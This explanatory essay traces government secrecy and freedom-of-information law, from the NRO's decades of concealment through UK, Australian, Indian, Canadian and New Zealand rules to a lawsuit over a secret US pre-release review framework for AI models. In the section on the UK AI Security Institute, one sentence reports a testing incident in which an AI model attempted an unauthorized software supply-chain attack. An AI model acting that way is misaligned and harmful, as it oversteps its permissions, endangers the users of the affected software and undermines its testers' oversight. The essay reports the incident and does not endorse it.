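The satellite program was partly public at first. The CIA developed Corona in secret, but the Air Force worked openly on another system, SAMOS. Richelson (2008) recounts in *Out of the Black* that President Eisenhower wanted SAMOS to remain unclassified, except for its operations, its pictures and work on sharper cameras. The Pentagon's April 1961 telephone directory listed the SAMOS director and had an entry for satellite reconnaissance.

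President Kennedy reversed this policy. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and he feared that its leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if the United States admitted to spying from space. Some advisers objected that a covert program would be easier to portray as illicit, according to Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*. By the fall of 1961 the Pentagon had stopped acknowledging SAMOS launches. A 1963 security memo stated that the NRO's name was Secret and that the existence of the program it managed was Top Secret.

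The government could not hide rocket launches, so it used cover stories. The CIA historian Ruffner (1996) notes in *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* that it called the first Corona flights "Discoverer" and presented them as scientific and engineering tests. The NRO's first director, Joseph Charyk, was publicly the Under Secretary of the Air Force. NRO staff acknowledged only the service or agency they had come from.

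Vaguely named lines in the defense budget concealed the NRO's funding. The official history *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001) quotes former Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recalling that only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew about the office at first. In the 1960s, the congressional subcommittees responsible for all the intelligence agencies typically met five times a year, for a few hours. Some members preferred this arrangement, including Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who said there were subjects on which he "would rather not have" information.

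### Leaks and official silence

The *New York Times* mentioned the NRO in January 1971, but so briefly that other reporters did not follow it up. In 1973 a congressional report disclosed the office by accident, and the *Washington Post* published a long article about it that December. For several years after that, Pentagon press officers would confirm that the NRO existed if asked, but the government did not regard this as declassification. In 1980 a consultant mentioned the practice in a paper on whether to acknowledge the office. Richelson reports that the NRO's deputy director apparently circled the sentence, and that the press officers later stopped confirming the office's existence.

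The government kept even its list of leaks about the NRO secret. In January 1974 a CIA security official summarized eight press references to the NRO in a memo, and the National Security Archive later obtained a heavily redacted copy. The Black Vault (2020) requested a mandatory declassification review in August 2019 and received what appears to be the same memo with only one name removed.

Officials had several reasons for refusing to admit what newspapers had already printed. Richard Helms, Director of Central Intelligence until 1973, feared a "slippery slope" from a harmless disclosure to damaging ones. In 1976 the head of the NSA worried that a paper about acknowledging photographic satellites would reveal to uncleared officials that other satellites intercepted communications. Diplomats had to consider how foreign governments, including allies that hosted ground stations, would react.

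Secrecy also caused problems for the government. In 1972 President Nixon signed an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and Laird wanted to acknowledge the satellites so that the public would believe the United States could detect cheating. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected the idea. Two years later William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, pointed out that officials who faced questions about verification had to either break security rules or seem evasive.

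President Carter acknowledged the photographic satellites on October 1, 1978, to build support for a second treaty. According to Richelson, the State Department studied the reaction and found that the harms some officials had feared did not occur. A November memo to the Director of Central Intelligence also found no adverse reaction, but noted that, as intelligence officials had predicted, the admission had not relieved public doubts about the treaty.

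This experience weakened the case for keeping the NRO secret, since the most sensitive fact about the office was what it did. It does not prove that Kennedy was wrong in 1961, because by 1978 the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites and had largely stopped objecting to American ones. In 1979, memos on a plan to reform secrecy rules stated that the names of the NRO and its program "fail to meet the test of classification". The Carter administration left office before carrying out the plan, and the names stayed secret until 1992. In a 1991 magazine article, Stansfield Turner, Carter's Director of Central Intelligence, had to call the NRO the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency".

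### What acknowledgement made possible

In 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee, an outside panel and the director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), Martin Faga, all favored acknowledging that the office existed. The Department of Defense's one-page *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) confirmed the office's existence, described its mission and chain of command, named three officials and gave a Pentagon address. It added that nothing else about the NRO was declassified.

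Officials had spent months preparing, partly because they expected FOIA requests. The Pentagon drafted a bill to exempt the NRO from disclosing its organization, functions and intelligence files. Nobody introduced it, but the NRO later received an exemption from searching its operational files, similar to the CIA's.

Requests that named the agency could still produce many documents. Of the 32 numbered items in Richelson's collection on the NRO's secrecy, 27 came from FOIA requests, including most of those documenting the internal debate over whether to acknowledge the office's existence. Before 1992, the NRO could have refused to confirm that it had a budget justification. In *Aftergood v. National Reconnaissance Office* (2006), a federal judge ruled that it could not use the operational files exemption to avoid processing a request for that document, so it had to review the document and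 release the unclassified parts.

Helms was right that one disclosure would lead to others:

| Date | What the government acknowledged |
|---|---|
| October 1978 | It uses satellites to take reconnaissance photographs |
| June 1987 | Some of those photographs arrive in near-real time |
| September 1992 | The NRO exists |
| February 1995 | Corona and two related systems, Argon and Lanyard, photographed the Earth from 1960 to 1972 |
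| September 1996 | Satellites also collect signals intelligence |

However, officials made these decisions separately and could stop at each one. In 1992, for example, they considered releasing the NRO's organizational structure and chose to wait. The public record does not show that any of these admissions caused the damage Helms feared, although an assessment of such damage might itself be classified.

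### The Corona photographs

Corona took its first pictures on August 18, 1960, on its 14th launch attempt, and its last on May 31, 1972, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Historical Imagery Declassification Fact Sheet*. By early 1994, a government task force had concluded that releasing the pictures would not threaten national security.

The release still took another year. Some officials worried about admitting that the United States had photographed friendly countries or its own territory. Ruffner describes a more persistent fear that releasing these pictures would make it harder to refuse FOIA requests about later satellites. Government lawyers then advised that only the President could declassify a satellite system. Vice President Al Gore, who wanted the pictures for environmental research, had Corona handled separately from the general order on 25-year-old records that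 the White House was preparing.

President Clinton signed the White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) on February 22, and Vice President Gore announced it at CIA headquarters two days later. The order required agencies to declassify the satellite images and transfer them within 18 months. The CIA's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995) put the total at more than 800,000 images, the sharpest with a resolution of six feet. The images gave scientists a record of the Earth's surface more than a decade longer than that from Landsat, the civilian satellite program that began in 1972.

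The order covered only the pictures. Intelligence reports based on them remained classified, and the CIA had no procedure for reviewing Corona documents. A temporary team spent two weeks reading about 350 pages line by line for a book of historical documents. Senior officials raised the FOIA concern again, then approved publication about two weeks before the conference where the CIA planned to release the book. The release of this material did not depend on a public request, and until February 1995 few people outside the government could have described the material well enough to request it.

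### The headquarters and the unspent money

In August 1994 the public learned that the NRO was building a headquarters of about a million square feet in Chantilly, Virginia. The government had acknowledged the agency nearly two years earlier but had kept the building secret. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that local officials had been told it was for the aerospace company Rockwell. A resident who wondered about the four towers therefore had no reason to send the NRO a FOIA request.

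Senate auditors had examined the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) headquarters project during a survey of intelligence facilities, and the leaders of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence persuaded President Clinton to declassify it. Two days after the announcement, the committee held a public hearing, published as *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995). The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, said the price had been hard to establish. At a 1992 briefing, the NRO had given his staff a cost per square foot that implied a total of $186 million. A chart it supplied in 1994 showed $347 million, and the figure was $310 million when the project became public.

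The vice chairman, John Warner, said the NRO had "buried" the funding in its base budget, which combined many operating costs. In 1990 Congress had required the NRO to get approval before acquiring land and buildings, and Warner said it had not sought specific approval for this project. But he rejected press reports that Congress had known nothing about the building, and both men admitted that the committee could have asked more questions.

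*Westfields* (Moreno, 2015), an article from the NRO's own history center, defends the agency. Senators had pressed the NRO to consolidate its scattered offices, and a joint Defense Department and CIA review in November 1994 found that the project's price was reasonable and that there was no evidence the NRO had misled Congress. The review also found that the project lacked adequate oversight and that the NRO's reports to Congress were insufficient and often unclear. The NRO may therefore have left Congress without a usable account of its spending even if it concealed nothing deliberately.

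The inquiry exposed a larger problem, which was that NRO managers had let unspent money accumulate because Congress paid in advance for satellites that took years to build. One Senate aide called it a "pot of gold", according to the *Los Angeles Times*, and congressional staff believed that some of it had helped pay for the headquarters, which had 30% more office space than the NRO needed. In February 1996 the Defense Secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence removed the NRO's two top officials. That May the *New York Times* reported that the unspent money totaled about $4 billion, nearly twice what Congress had been told.

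### Whether the secrecy was worth it

Supporters of the NRO's secrecy say it had benefits besides hiding satellites from the Soviet Union. Jimmie Hill, a longtime deputy director, told Laurie that a small group working informally could avoid the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules and build new technology quickly. The satellites were very successful, and in the early 1960s silence about them may have helped Soviet leaders tolerate them without losing face.

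Neither benefit required keeping the NRO's name secret until 1992. Congress could have let an acknowledged agency buy satellites under special rules. The Soviet Union also had far better sources than official Pentagon statements. In 1978 the government prosecuted William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11, then the newest photographic satellite. The manual's contents plainly needed protection, but the government also went on protecting the name of an agency that the *Washington Post* had reported on.

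Secrecy about the NRO's existence was probably only one cause of its weak financial control. Unspent money kept accumulating after the government acknowledged the agency in 1992, and the members of Congress responsible for its budget had known about it throughout. Lump-sum budget lines, advance payments and the small number of people who reviewed them were more direct causes. Auditors with clearances uncovered the problems, but acknowledgement made it possible to discuss them at a public hearing, after which the NRO had to improve its accounting.

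### Special access programs

The government still runs programs it does not acknowledge. Under Executive Order 13526, a few senior officials, including the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, can create a special access program when they consider the threat to particular information exceptional and the normal rules for access inadequate. Even people with a Top Secret clearance then need approval for that specific program, and under the order the number of people with access should ordinarily be small.

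The government admits that an acknowledged special access program exists but protects its details. It keeps even the existence of an unacknowledged program secret, and the budget might not link the program to its funding. The defense secretary must normally report special access programs to the congressional defense committees each year, but can waive the usual report for the most sensitive ones and inform only the committees' senior members.

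The F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. When one crashed in a California forest in 1986, killing its pilot, the Air Force closed the area and refused to identify the aircraft. A journalist could have requested the accident report by date and place, but could not have asked about the plane's earlier accidents without knowing what the plane was. If an unacknowledged program leaves no visible trace, a requester has to guess at its subject, and the agency can answer with a Glomar response.

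The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a section of the proposed law that would require the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to jointly review special access programs and their intelligence equivalents, controlled access programs. The review would cover the programs' processes, oversight and management.

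### The fight over the intelligence budget

The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of public money, but for most of the Cold War the government did not publish even its total spending on intelligence. William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued to obtain the CIA's accounts, and in *United States v. Richardson* (1974) the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked standing. In 1976 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies recommended publishing the total, without success.

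After Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists sued under FOIA in 1997, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, disclosed the first official figure for the total intelligence budget, $26.6 billion for that fiscal year. Tenet released the next year's total voluntarily but withheld the 1999 total. He argued that comparing successive figures would reveal how the government judged its own strengths and weaknesses, which is a version of the mosaic argument. A federal judge accepted this reasoning in 1999.

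Congress overrode that position in 2007, after the 9/11 Commission recommended disclosure. The first total published under the new law was $43.5 billion for fiscal 2007. A 2010 law also required disclosure of the amount the President requests each year, and the Director of National Intelligence disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026. The President can withhold a figure if publishing it would damage national security, but the government has continued to publish the totals, which makes Tenet's prediction of harm look weak.

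The total excludes the Pentagon's separate military intelligence budget and does not show how much each agency receives, so nobody could have used it to find the NRO's unspent billions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence puts the detailed amounts in a classified schedule that has the force of law. The best public figure for the NRO's budget, a request of $10.3 billion for fiscal year 2013, comes from a document that Edward Snowden leaked to the *Washington Post* that year.

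## Security agencies in the information laws of the United Kingdom and other countries

In the United States, FOIA applies to the intelligence agencies, so to withhold a record they usually have to show that its contents qualify for an exemption. Some other countries exclude their intelligence agencies from their information laws altogether. The difference is clearest for harmless records, such as an agency's parking policy. A US agency should release the policy on request unless it can name an exemption that applies, while an excluded agency can ignore the request.

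The United Kingdom's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* does not count the security service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ as public authorities, so nobody can use it to request their records. For departments the Act covers, section 23 exempts information connected to the security agencies and section 24 exempts other national security information. A requester can complain about a refusal to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal and, on points of law, the Upper Tribunal.

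### Information connected to a security body

Section 23 exempts information that a listed security body supplied to a government department, directly or indirectly, or that relates to such a body. The list includes the three intelligence agencies, the special forces and the National Crime Agency. It also includes some bodies that supervise the agencies, such as Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the judges who approve surveillance warrants. The department does not have to show that release would do harm or, because the exemption is absolute, weigh the public interest.

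The section 23 exemption is broad because the words "relates to" cover "both a direct and indirect connection", according to a tribunal ruling quoted in *Section 23*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). If the connection is too remote for section 23 to apply, the ICO expects departments to consider separating out the material and releasing it, provided no other exemption applies. But the exemption can cover a whole file. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026), the Commissioner upheld the ministry's refusal to release any of a file called "Intelligence Services Bill".

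This was probably the bill that became the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which would make the file more than 30 years old. Departments must weigh the public interest in releasing section 23 information once a record is 20 years old, but only if the record is in the National Archives or its counterpart in Northern Ireland. A department that has not transferred an old file therefore keeps the absolute exemption.

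### Other national security information

Section 24 applies only to information outside section 23. The public authority must show that secrecy is "required" to safeguard national security, and the ICO's guidance, *Section 24*, defines "required" as reasonably necessary. The threat does not have to be direct or immediate. West Yorkshire's fire service, which ran a national control center, refused to give details of its vehicles because someone could copy one to get inside the center. The Commissioner accepted this reason without evidence of a planned attack.

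Departments can also use the mosaic argument under section 24, and can rely on information that terrorists might already have as well as on published facts. In a 2011 case, the First-tier Tribunal let the Ministry of Defence withhold a report on an official visit to an enriched uranium facility in the United States because someone could combine the report's technical details with other information to build a nuclear weapon.

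Unlike Exemption 1, section 24 requires the department to weigh the public interest in disclosure. In a case about government orders to airports on searching passengers, the requester, Philip Kalman, argued that people should be able to read rules if obstructing them could be a crime. The tribunal accepted this argument but still upheld the refusal. It reasoned that an attack on a plane would be so terrible that even a low risk of helping one justified secrecy. This reasoning can defeat almost any argument for disclosure, although the ICO says that a fanciful threat does not count.

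A complaint can lead to the release of some information even when it fails. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a requester challenged the department's use of section 24 to withhold information about the 2024 general election. The Commissioner sided with the department, but the department had released some of the information during the investigation.

Departments may also avoid saying which of the two exemptions applies. Citing only section 23 would reveal that a security body was involved, and citing only section 24 would suggest that none was. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* explains when a department can cite both. The First-tier Tribunal gave the historian Andrew Lownie this kind of answer, ruling that the information he wanted was exempt under section 23 or section 24. It gave its full reasons only to the Commissioner and the Foreign Office.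 A requester in this position cannot tell whether arguments about the public interest could have made a difference.

### Certificates and refusals to confirm or deny

A minister can strengthen a refusal by signing a certificate. Only a Cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can do so, and the effect depends on the exemption:

| | Section 23 certificate | Section 24 certificate |
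|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A listed body supplied the information, or the information relates to one | National security requires the exemption |
| Can it cover future information? | The Act does not expressly say so | Yes |
| Does the public interest still count? | No, except for old records in the archives | Yes |
| When a tribunal can cancel it | The information has no such connection to a listed body | The minister had no reasonable grounds for signing it |

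A separate power lets a Cabinet minister veto a decision by the Commissioner that the public interest favors release. The UK Supreme Court narrowed this power in 2015 in a case about letters from Prince Charles to government departments.

Sections 23 and 24 also let authorities refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information, as a US agency does in a Glomar response. The authority only has to show that one of the two answers would reveal something exempt. The ICO gives the example of someone asking the Home Office whether anyone has had permission to tap a certain company's phones. A "no" would reveal that MI5 had not tapped them, which is information relating to a security body, even though a "yes" might reveal little because the police can tap phones too.

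The ICO accepts an authority's use of section 23 only if there is a realistic possibility that a security body is involved and that the authority would know about it. A parish council, the lowest level of local government, could not use the section to avoid answering a question about an assassination plot, because nobody would expect the council to have such information. Police forces can meet this test more easily. The campaign group Privacy International asked for records on devices that imitate phone masts to track mobile phones. Its report *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018) says that every body the group asked refused to confirm or deny having any.

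Challenging such a refusal is slow. In *Simon Curtin v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the Ministry of Defence first refused to confirm or deny in December 2023. The Commissioner ruled on the complaint in October 2024, upholding the refusal.

### The legal advice on a drone strike

In 2015 a British drone strike in Syria killed two British citizens. The journalist Jenna Corderoy and Yasmine Ahmed, the director of the campaign group Rights Watch UK, separately asked for information that included the Attorney General's legal advice on the strike. The Attorney General's Office and the Cabinet Office refused, citing section 23 (The Register, *ICO slammed for 'unfair' approach to FoI appeal by UK judges*, 2018). They also cited two exemptions for legal advice, both subject to a public interest test.

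The two offices initially disagreed about whether section 23 covered all the advice or only part of it. The Commissioner did not read the advice. She relied on a senior Cabinet Office official's assurance that section 23 covered all of it, according to Rights and Security International's *Upper Tribunal rejects the UK Government's blanket national security claim*.

In *Corderoy and Ahmed v Information Commissioner, Attorney General's Office and Cabinet Office* (2017), the Upper Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner's approach "fell well short of what was required under FOIA" and was unfair, because it let the government decide a challenge to its own refusal. The tribunal also found that some of the legal analysis would still be intelligible if the government separated it from the rest of the advice, and that section 23 did not cover that part. Parliament and the public, as well as the agencies,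 were interested in whether the strike was lawful.

The tribunal could therefore weigh the public interest in releasing that part of the advice. It decided that the public interest favored confidentiality, so the requesters did not get the analysis even though they had won the argument about section 23.

The Upper Tribunal held in *Commissioner of the Police of the Metropolis v Information Commissioner* (2021), which concerned a request by the journalist Martin Rosenbaum, that the *Corderoy* argument about section 23 was wrong in law. A tribunal must ask whether the information relates to a listed body, and may not go on to ask whether Parliament intended an absolute exemption to cover it. The ICO's guidance still quotes the rejected paragraph. If someone requested the same legal analysis today, a tribunal might well find that section 23 covered it and not consider the public interest.

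The 2021 ruling also established that an authority can refuse to confirm or deny under section 23 even if the information is already public. An American requester can sometimes defeat a Glomar response by pointing to an official statement, but that argument is much weaker in Britain.

*Corderoy* had a more lasting effect on how the Commissioner investigates. The ICO will still accept a written explanation instead of the information, but only if section 23 plausibly covers everything and the explanation comes from a senior official who has read the material. In less clear cases it questions the department and may ask to see the information, and it can compel the department to provide it. Under section 24 it expects to read the information in most cases. British reviewers therefore have fairly strong powers to check the facts, but these help a requester less under section 23, because that exemption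 depends only on whether the information is connected to a security body.

### Requests about the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their developers release them. It is not on the section 23 list and has always been part of an ordinary department. This was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the Prime Minister split up DSIT's work and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Act also covers the Cabinet Office, so anyone can still request the institute's records.

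How strongly the Act protects a record from disclosure may depend on who the institute worked with. DSIT told Parliament in a letter that the institute builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre and works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The cyber center is part of GCHQ, so section 23 would cover any assessment it sent to the institute, even a harmless one. The defense laboratory is not listed in section 23, so to withhold its findings about the same AI model, the Cabinet Office would normally need another exemption, such as section 24 or the defense exemption, and would have to weigh the public interest.

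The institute's test results would also fall outside section 23 unless they related to a listed body. A minister could sign a section 24 certificate covering a class of future results, although the public interest test would still apply. Exemptions unrelated to security may matter just as much. AI companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and the Act protects commercial interests and information that an authority receives in confidence. It also protects unfinished research that the authority intends to publish.

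The published requests about the institute concern less sensitive matters. In September 2024, someone asked about an AI safety conference it was organizing in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and explained how the institute chose whom to invite and who would pay for travel. DSIT withheld the invitees' names as personal data. The requester complained that DSIT had not answered everything, and DSIT provided more information nine days later in *FOI2024-00441* (2024).

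Another requester asked what financial interests the investor Matt Clifford had declared for his roles at the institute and in preparing the government's AI plan. DSIT published his declaration as a result but withheld the value of his shareholdings, according to its *Response* (2024). DSIT did not cite a security exemption in any of these replies.

DSIT also answered a request about its own work with OpenAI. It confirmed that it had run no trials under their agreement more than seven months after signing it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).

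None of these requesters asked for test results or incident reports, so the replies do not show how the government would apply the security exemptions to the institute's main work. The government has been guarded about that work elsewhere. When a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

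The AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings voluntarily. In October 2026 it posted an investigation of an incident in its own testing, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attempted an unauthorized software supply-chain attack. Someone requesting the underlying records could now describe them precisely.

### Four other countries

Australia and India exclude their intelligence agencies, while Canada and New Zealand cover them:

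| Country and law | Does it cover the intelligence agencies? | Main test for other national security information |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Freedom of Information Act 1982 | No | Release would, or could reasonably be expected to, damage security |
| India, Right to Information Act 2005 | Only for allegations of corruption or human rights violations | Release would harm security, and the public interest does not outweigh the harm |
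| Canada, Access to Information Act 1983 | Yes | Release could reasonably be expected to injure defense, foreign relations or efforts against hostile activities |
| New Zealand, Official Information Act 1982 | Yes | Release would be likely to prejudice security, defense or foreign relations |

Australia's exclusion, much like section 23, also covers an agency's documents when other departments hold them. If the domestic security agency, ASIO, sends a report to the Treasury, the information law does not cover the report or any extract from it. But the exclusion applies only to documents that came from the agency. If Treasury officials wrote about ASIO using their own information, they could withhold the document only by showing that release could cause damage, whereas a British department would only have to say that it related to a security body. People can also apply to Australia's National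 Archives for ASIO files more than 20 years old, and the archives decide whether to release them based on their contents.

India's government can add security and intelligence organizations to the list of those exempt from its information law by issuing a notice, without passing a new law. It added the Central Bureau of Investigation, which handles major corruption cases, in 2011 and CERT-In, which responds to cyberattacks, in 2023. The list also includes the main defense research organization.

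Indian law has an exception for allegations of corruption and human rights violations that British law lacks. In 2024 the Delhi High Court ruled that the Central Bureau of Investigation could not rely on its place on the list of exempt agencies to refuse information about alleged corruption in a public hospital's purchases. For human rights allegations, the requester also needs the approval of the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals. The exception does not cover information about an accident or a failed project unless it involves such an allegation.

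In Canada, anyone entitled to request information can send a request to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or to the signals intelligence agency. In addition to the harm test, the law requires the government to withhold information it received in confidence from another country, unless that country agrees to its release or has already published it. Some security investigation records are exempt for 20 years without proof of harm. The Information Commissioner can order disclosure, subject to review by the Federal Court, but the Attorney General can issue a certificate that excludes information from the law.

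New Zealand's courts have interpreted "likely" to mean a real and substantial risk. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints, can read the disputed records and recommend release. The agency must normally comply unless the Cabinet blocks the recommendation. The Prime Minister can also prevent such a recommendation by certifying that release would probably harm security. New Zealand's law covers more bodies than Britain's, but requesters cannot argue that the public interest outweighs a genuine risk to security, as they can under section 24 in Britain.

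### The Tshwane Principles and the evidence of harm

The Tshwane Principles are the best-known international standard for deciding between these approaches. Twenty-two organizations and academic centers drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries, and published them in June 2013. They are named after the South African municipality where the drafters finished the text. They do not bind any government, although the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed them that October.

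Under Principle 5, no public authority, including an intelligence agency, should be excluded from information law, and information should not be withheld merely because a particular authority or a foreign government produced it. Britain, Australia and India fail the first requirement. Britain also fails the second, because section 23 protects information because of its connection to an agency. Canada meets the first requirement, but its rule on foreign information conflicts with the second. New Zealand comes closest to meeting both, since it protects foreign information only if release would be likely to discourage other governments from sharing more.

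The strongest argument for excluding security agencies from information laws is that it gives sources and foreign partners certainty. An informant does not have to trust a reviewer to notice that a date or place name could identify him, and an allied agency does not have to trust a foreign tribunal. Exclusion also spares the agencies from reviewing records they would mostly withhold. But it also keeps secret records that could not endanger anyone, and leaves no independent reviewer to identify them.

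No government appears to have published evidence that applying its freedom of information law to its intelligence agencies damaged national security. Canada and New Zealand have had their agencies under such laws for more than four decades, and both still belong to the Five Eyes, the alliance through which they share intelligence with the United States, Britain and Australia. Their partners evidently tolerate this. It does not prove that releasing more would be safe, because both countries let their agencies withhold sensitive material, and a government might keep any damage secret.

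The clearest documented harm from a release under these laws was political. In 2011 the director of New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service released records about his briefings of the opposition leader, Phil Goff, in response to a request from the blogger Cameron Slater. Three years later the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Cheryl Gwyn, found that the agency had released incomplete, inaccurate and misleading information, which led to unfair criticism of Goff. The agency apologized to him. If the law had excluded the agency, Slater could not have made a formal request under it, but the director could still have chosen to publish the records.

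## A test case in the secret framework for reviewing AI models

In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four US agencies for the government's rules on reviewing advanced AI models before their release. It sued less than four weeks later. On October 30 the government replied that every record it had found was exempt from FOIA. The lawsuit, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, has already passed through most stages of a FOIA dispute, and the government has claimed four exemptions.

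### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump set up the review system on June 2, 2026, with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

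Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they are building is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure

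The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate to repair software flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

Some critics doubt that the system is voluntary, because the government had already forced a company to withdraw its models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Five Democratic senators described these events in an August letter published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). They added that OpenAI had limited access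 to its GPT-5.6 model after discussions with the administration.

### What officials said and what leaked

The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

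The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies and told them that the public would not see it. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Officials also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was keeping the text private.

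People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these details:

- A covered model is a closed one (its developer has not made it freely available to download) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- The framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them.
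- During the 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

The public has learned more about the framework from these leaks than from any official release. But the leaks are of little use in court, because they do not count as official acknowledgement.

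### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent its requests to four offices: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the White House; the White House science office; the Treasury; and the Commerce bureau that controls exports. It asked each for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the group wants only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture".

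The group also asked for faster processing, a request that FOIA gives agencies ten days to decide. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not reply in time, and the science office asked the group to submit its request another way.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1, three days before the usual 20-working-day limit expired for three of the agencies, so its case depended at first on its right to faster treatment. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order requiring the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over the records by September 30, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld.

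Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) gives several reasons why the request was urgent. Congress was deciding whether to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats and was due to expire on September 30. An administration official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing whether these would conflict with the federal framework. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the framework might have governed several releases before anyone outside could read it.

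By mid-September the science office had already released its first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) also quotes the group's lead lawyer, who expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

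The two sides reached an agreement that month. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms AI companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying trusted partners, and records showing the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the October refusal as coming "despite" the agreement. But an agency that agrees to process records by a certain date can still claim exemptions for them.

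ONCD sent the final answer on behalf of all four agencies on October 30, twelve weeks after the request. That is slow for a group that wanted the records in September, but fast compared with the years the NSA usually takes to answer complex requests. The lawsuit probably sped up the answer. It also got Protect Democracy an index, which agencies do not normally provide before a requester sues.

### The 30 withheld records

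ONCD withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits and regulation, describes the letter and index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
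| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

*Source: Bot Mutiny.*

Still, the index confirms that the framework is a finished document with a title, dated one day before the deadline in the June order. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, but seven pages leave little room for detailed rules on all four. That fits reports that it leaves important terms undefined.

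The first of the 28 messages is dated June 25, so the government was telling AI companies which partners could have early access five weeks before it completed the framework. The earliest messages may concern Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, whose developers were both limiting access to trusted partners by June 26. The messages continued after the request and the lawsuit, at an average of more than two a week. ONCD said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to it. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government approves them, although the index does not show how often it refuses.

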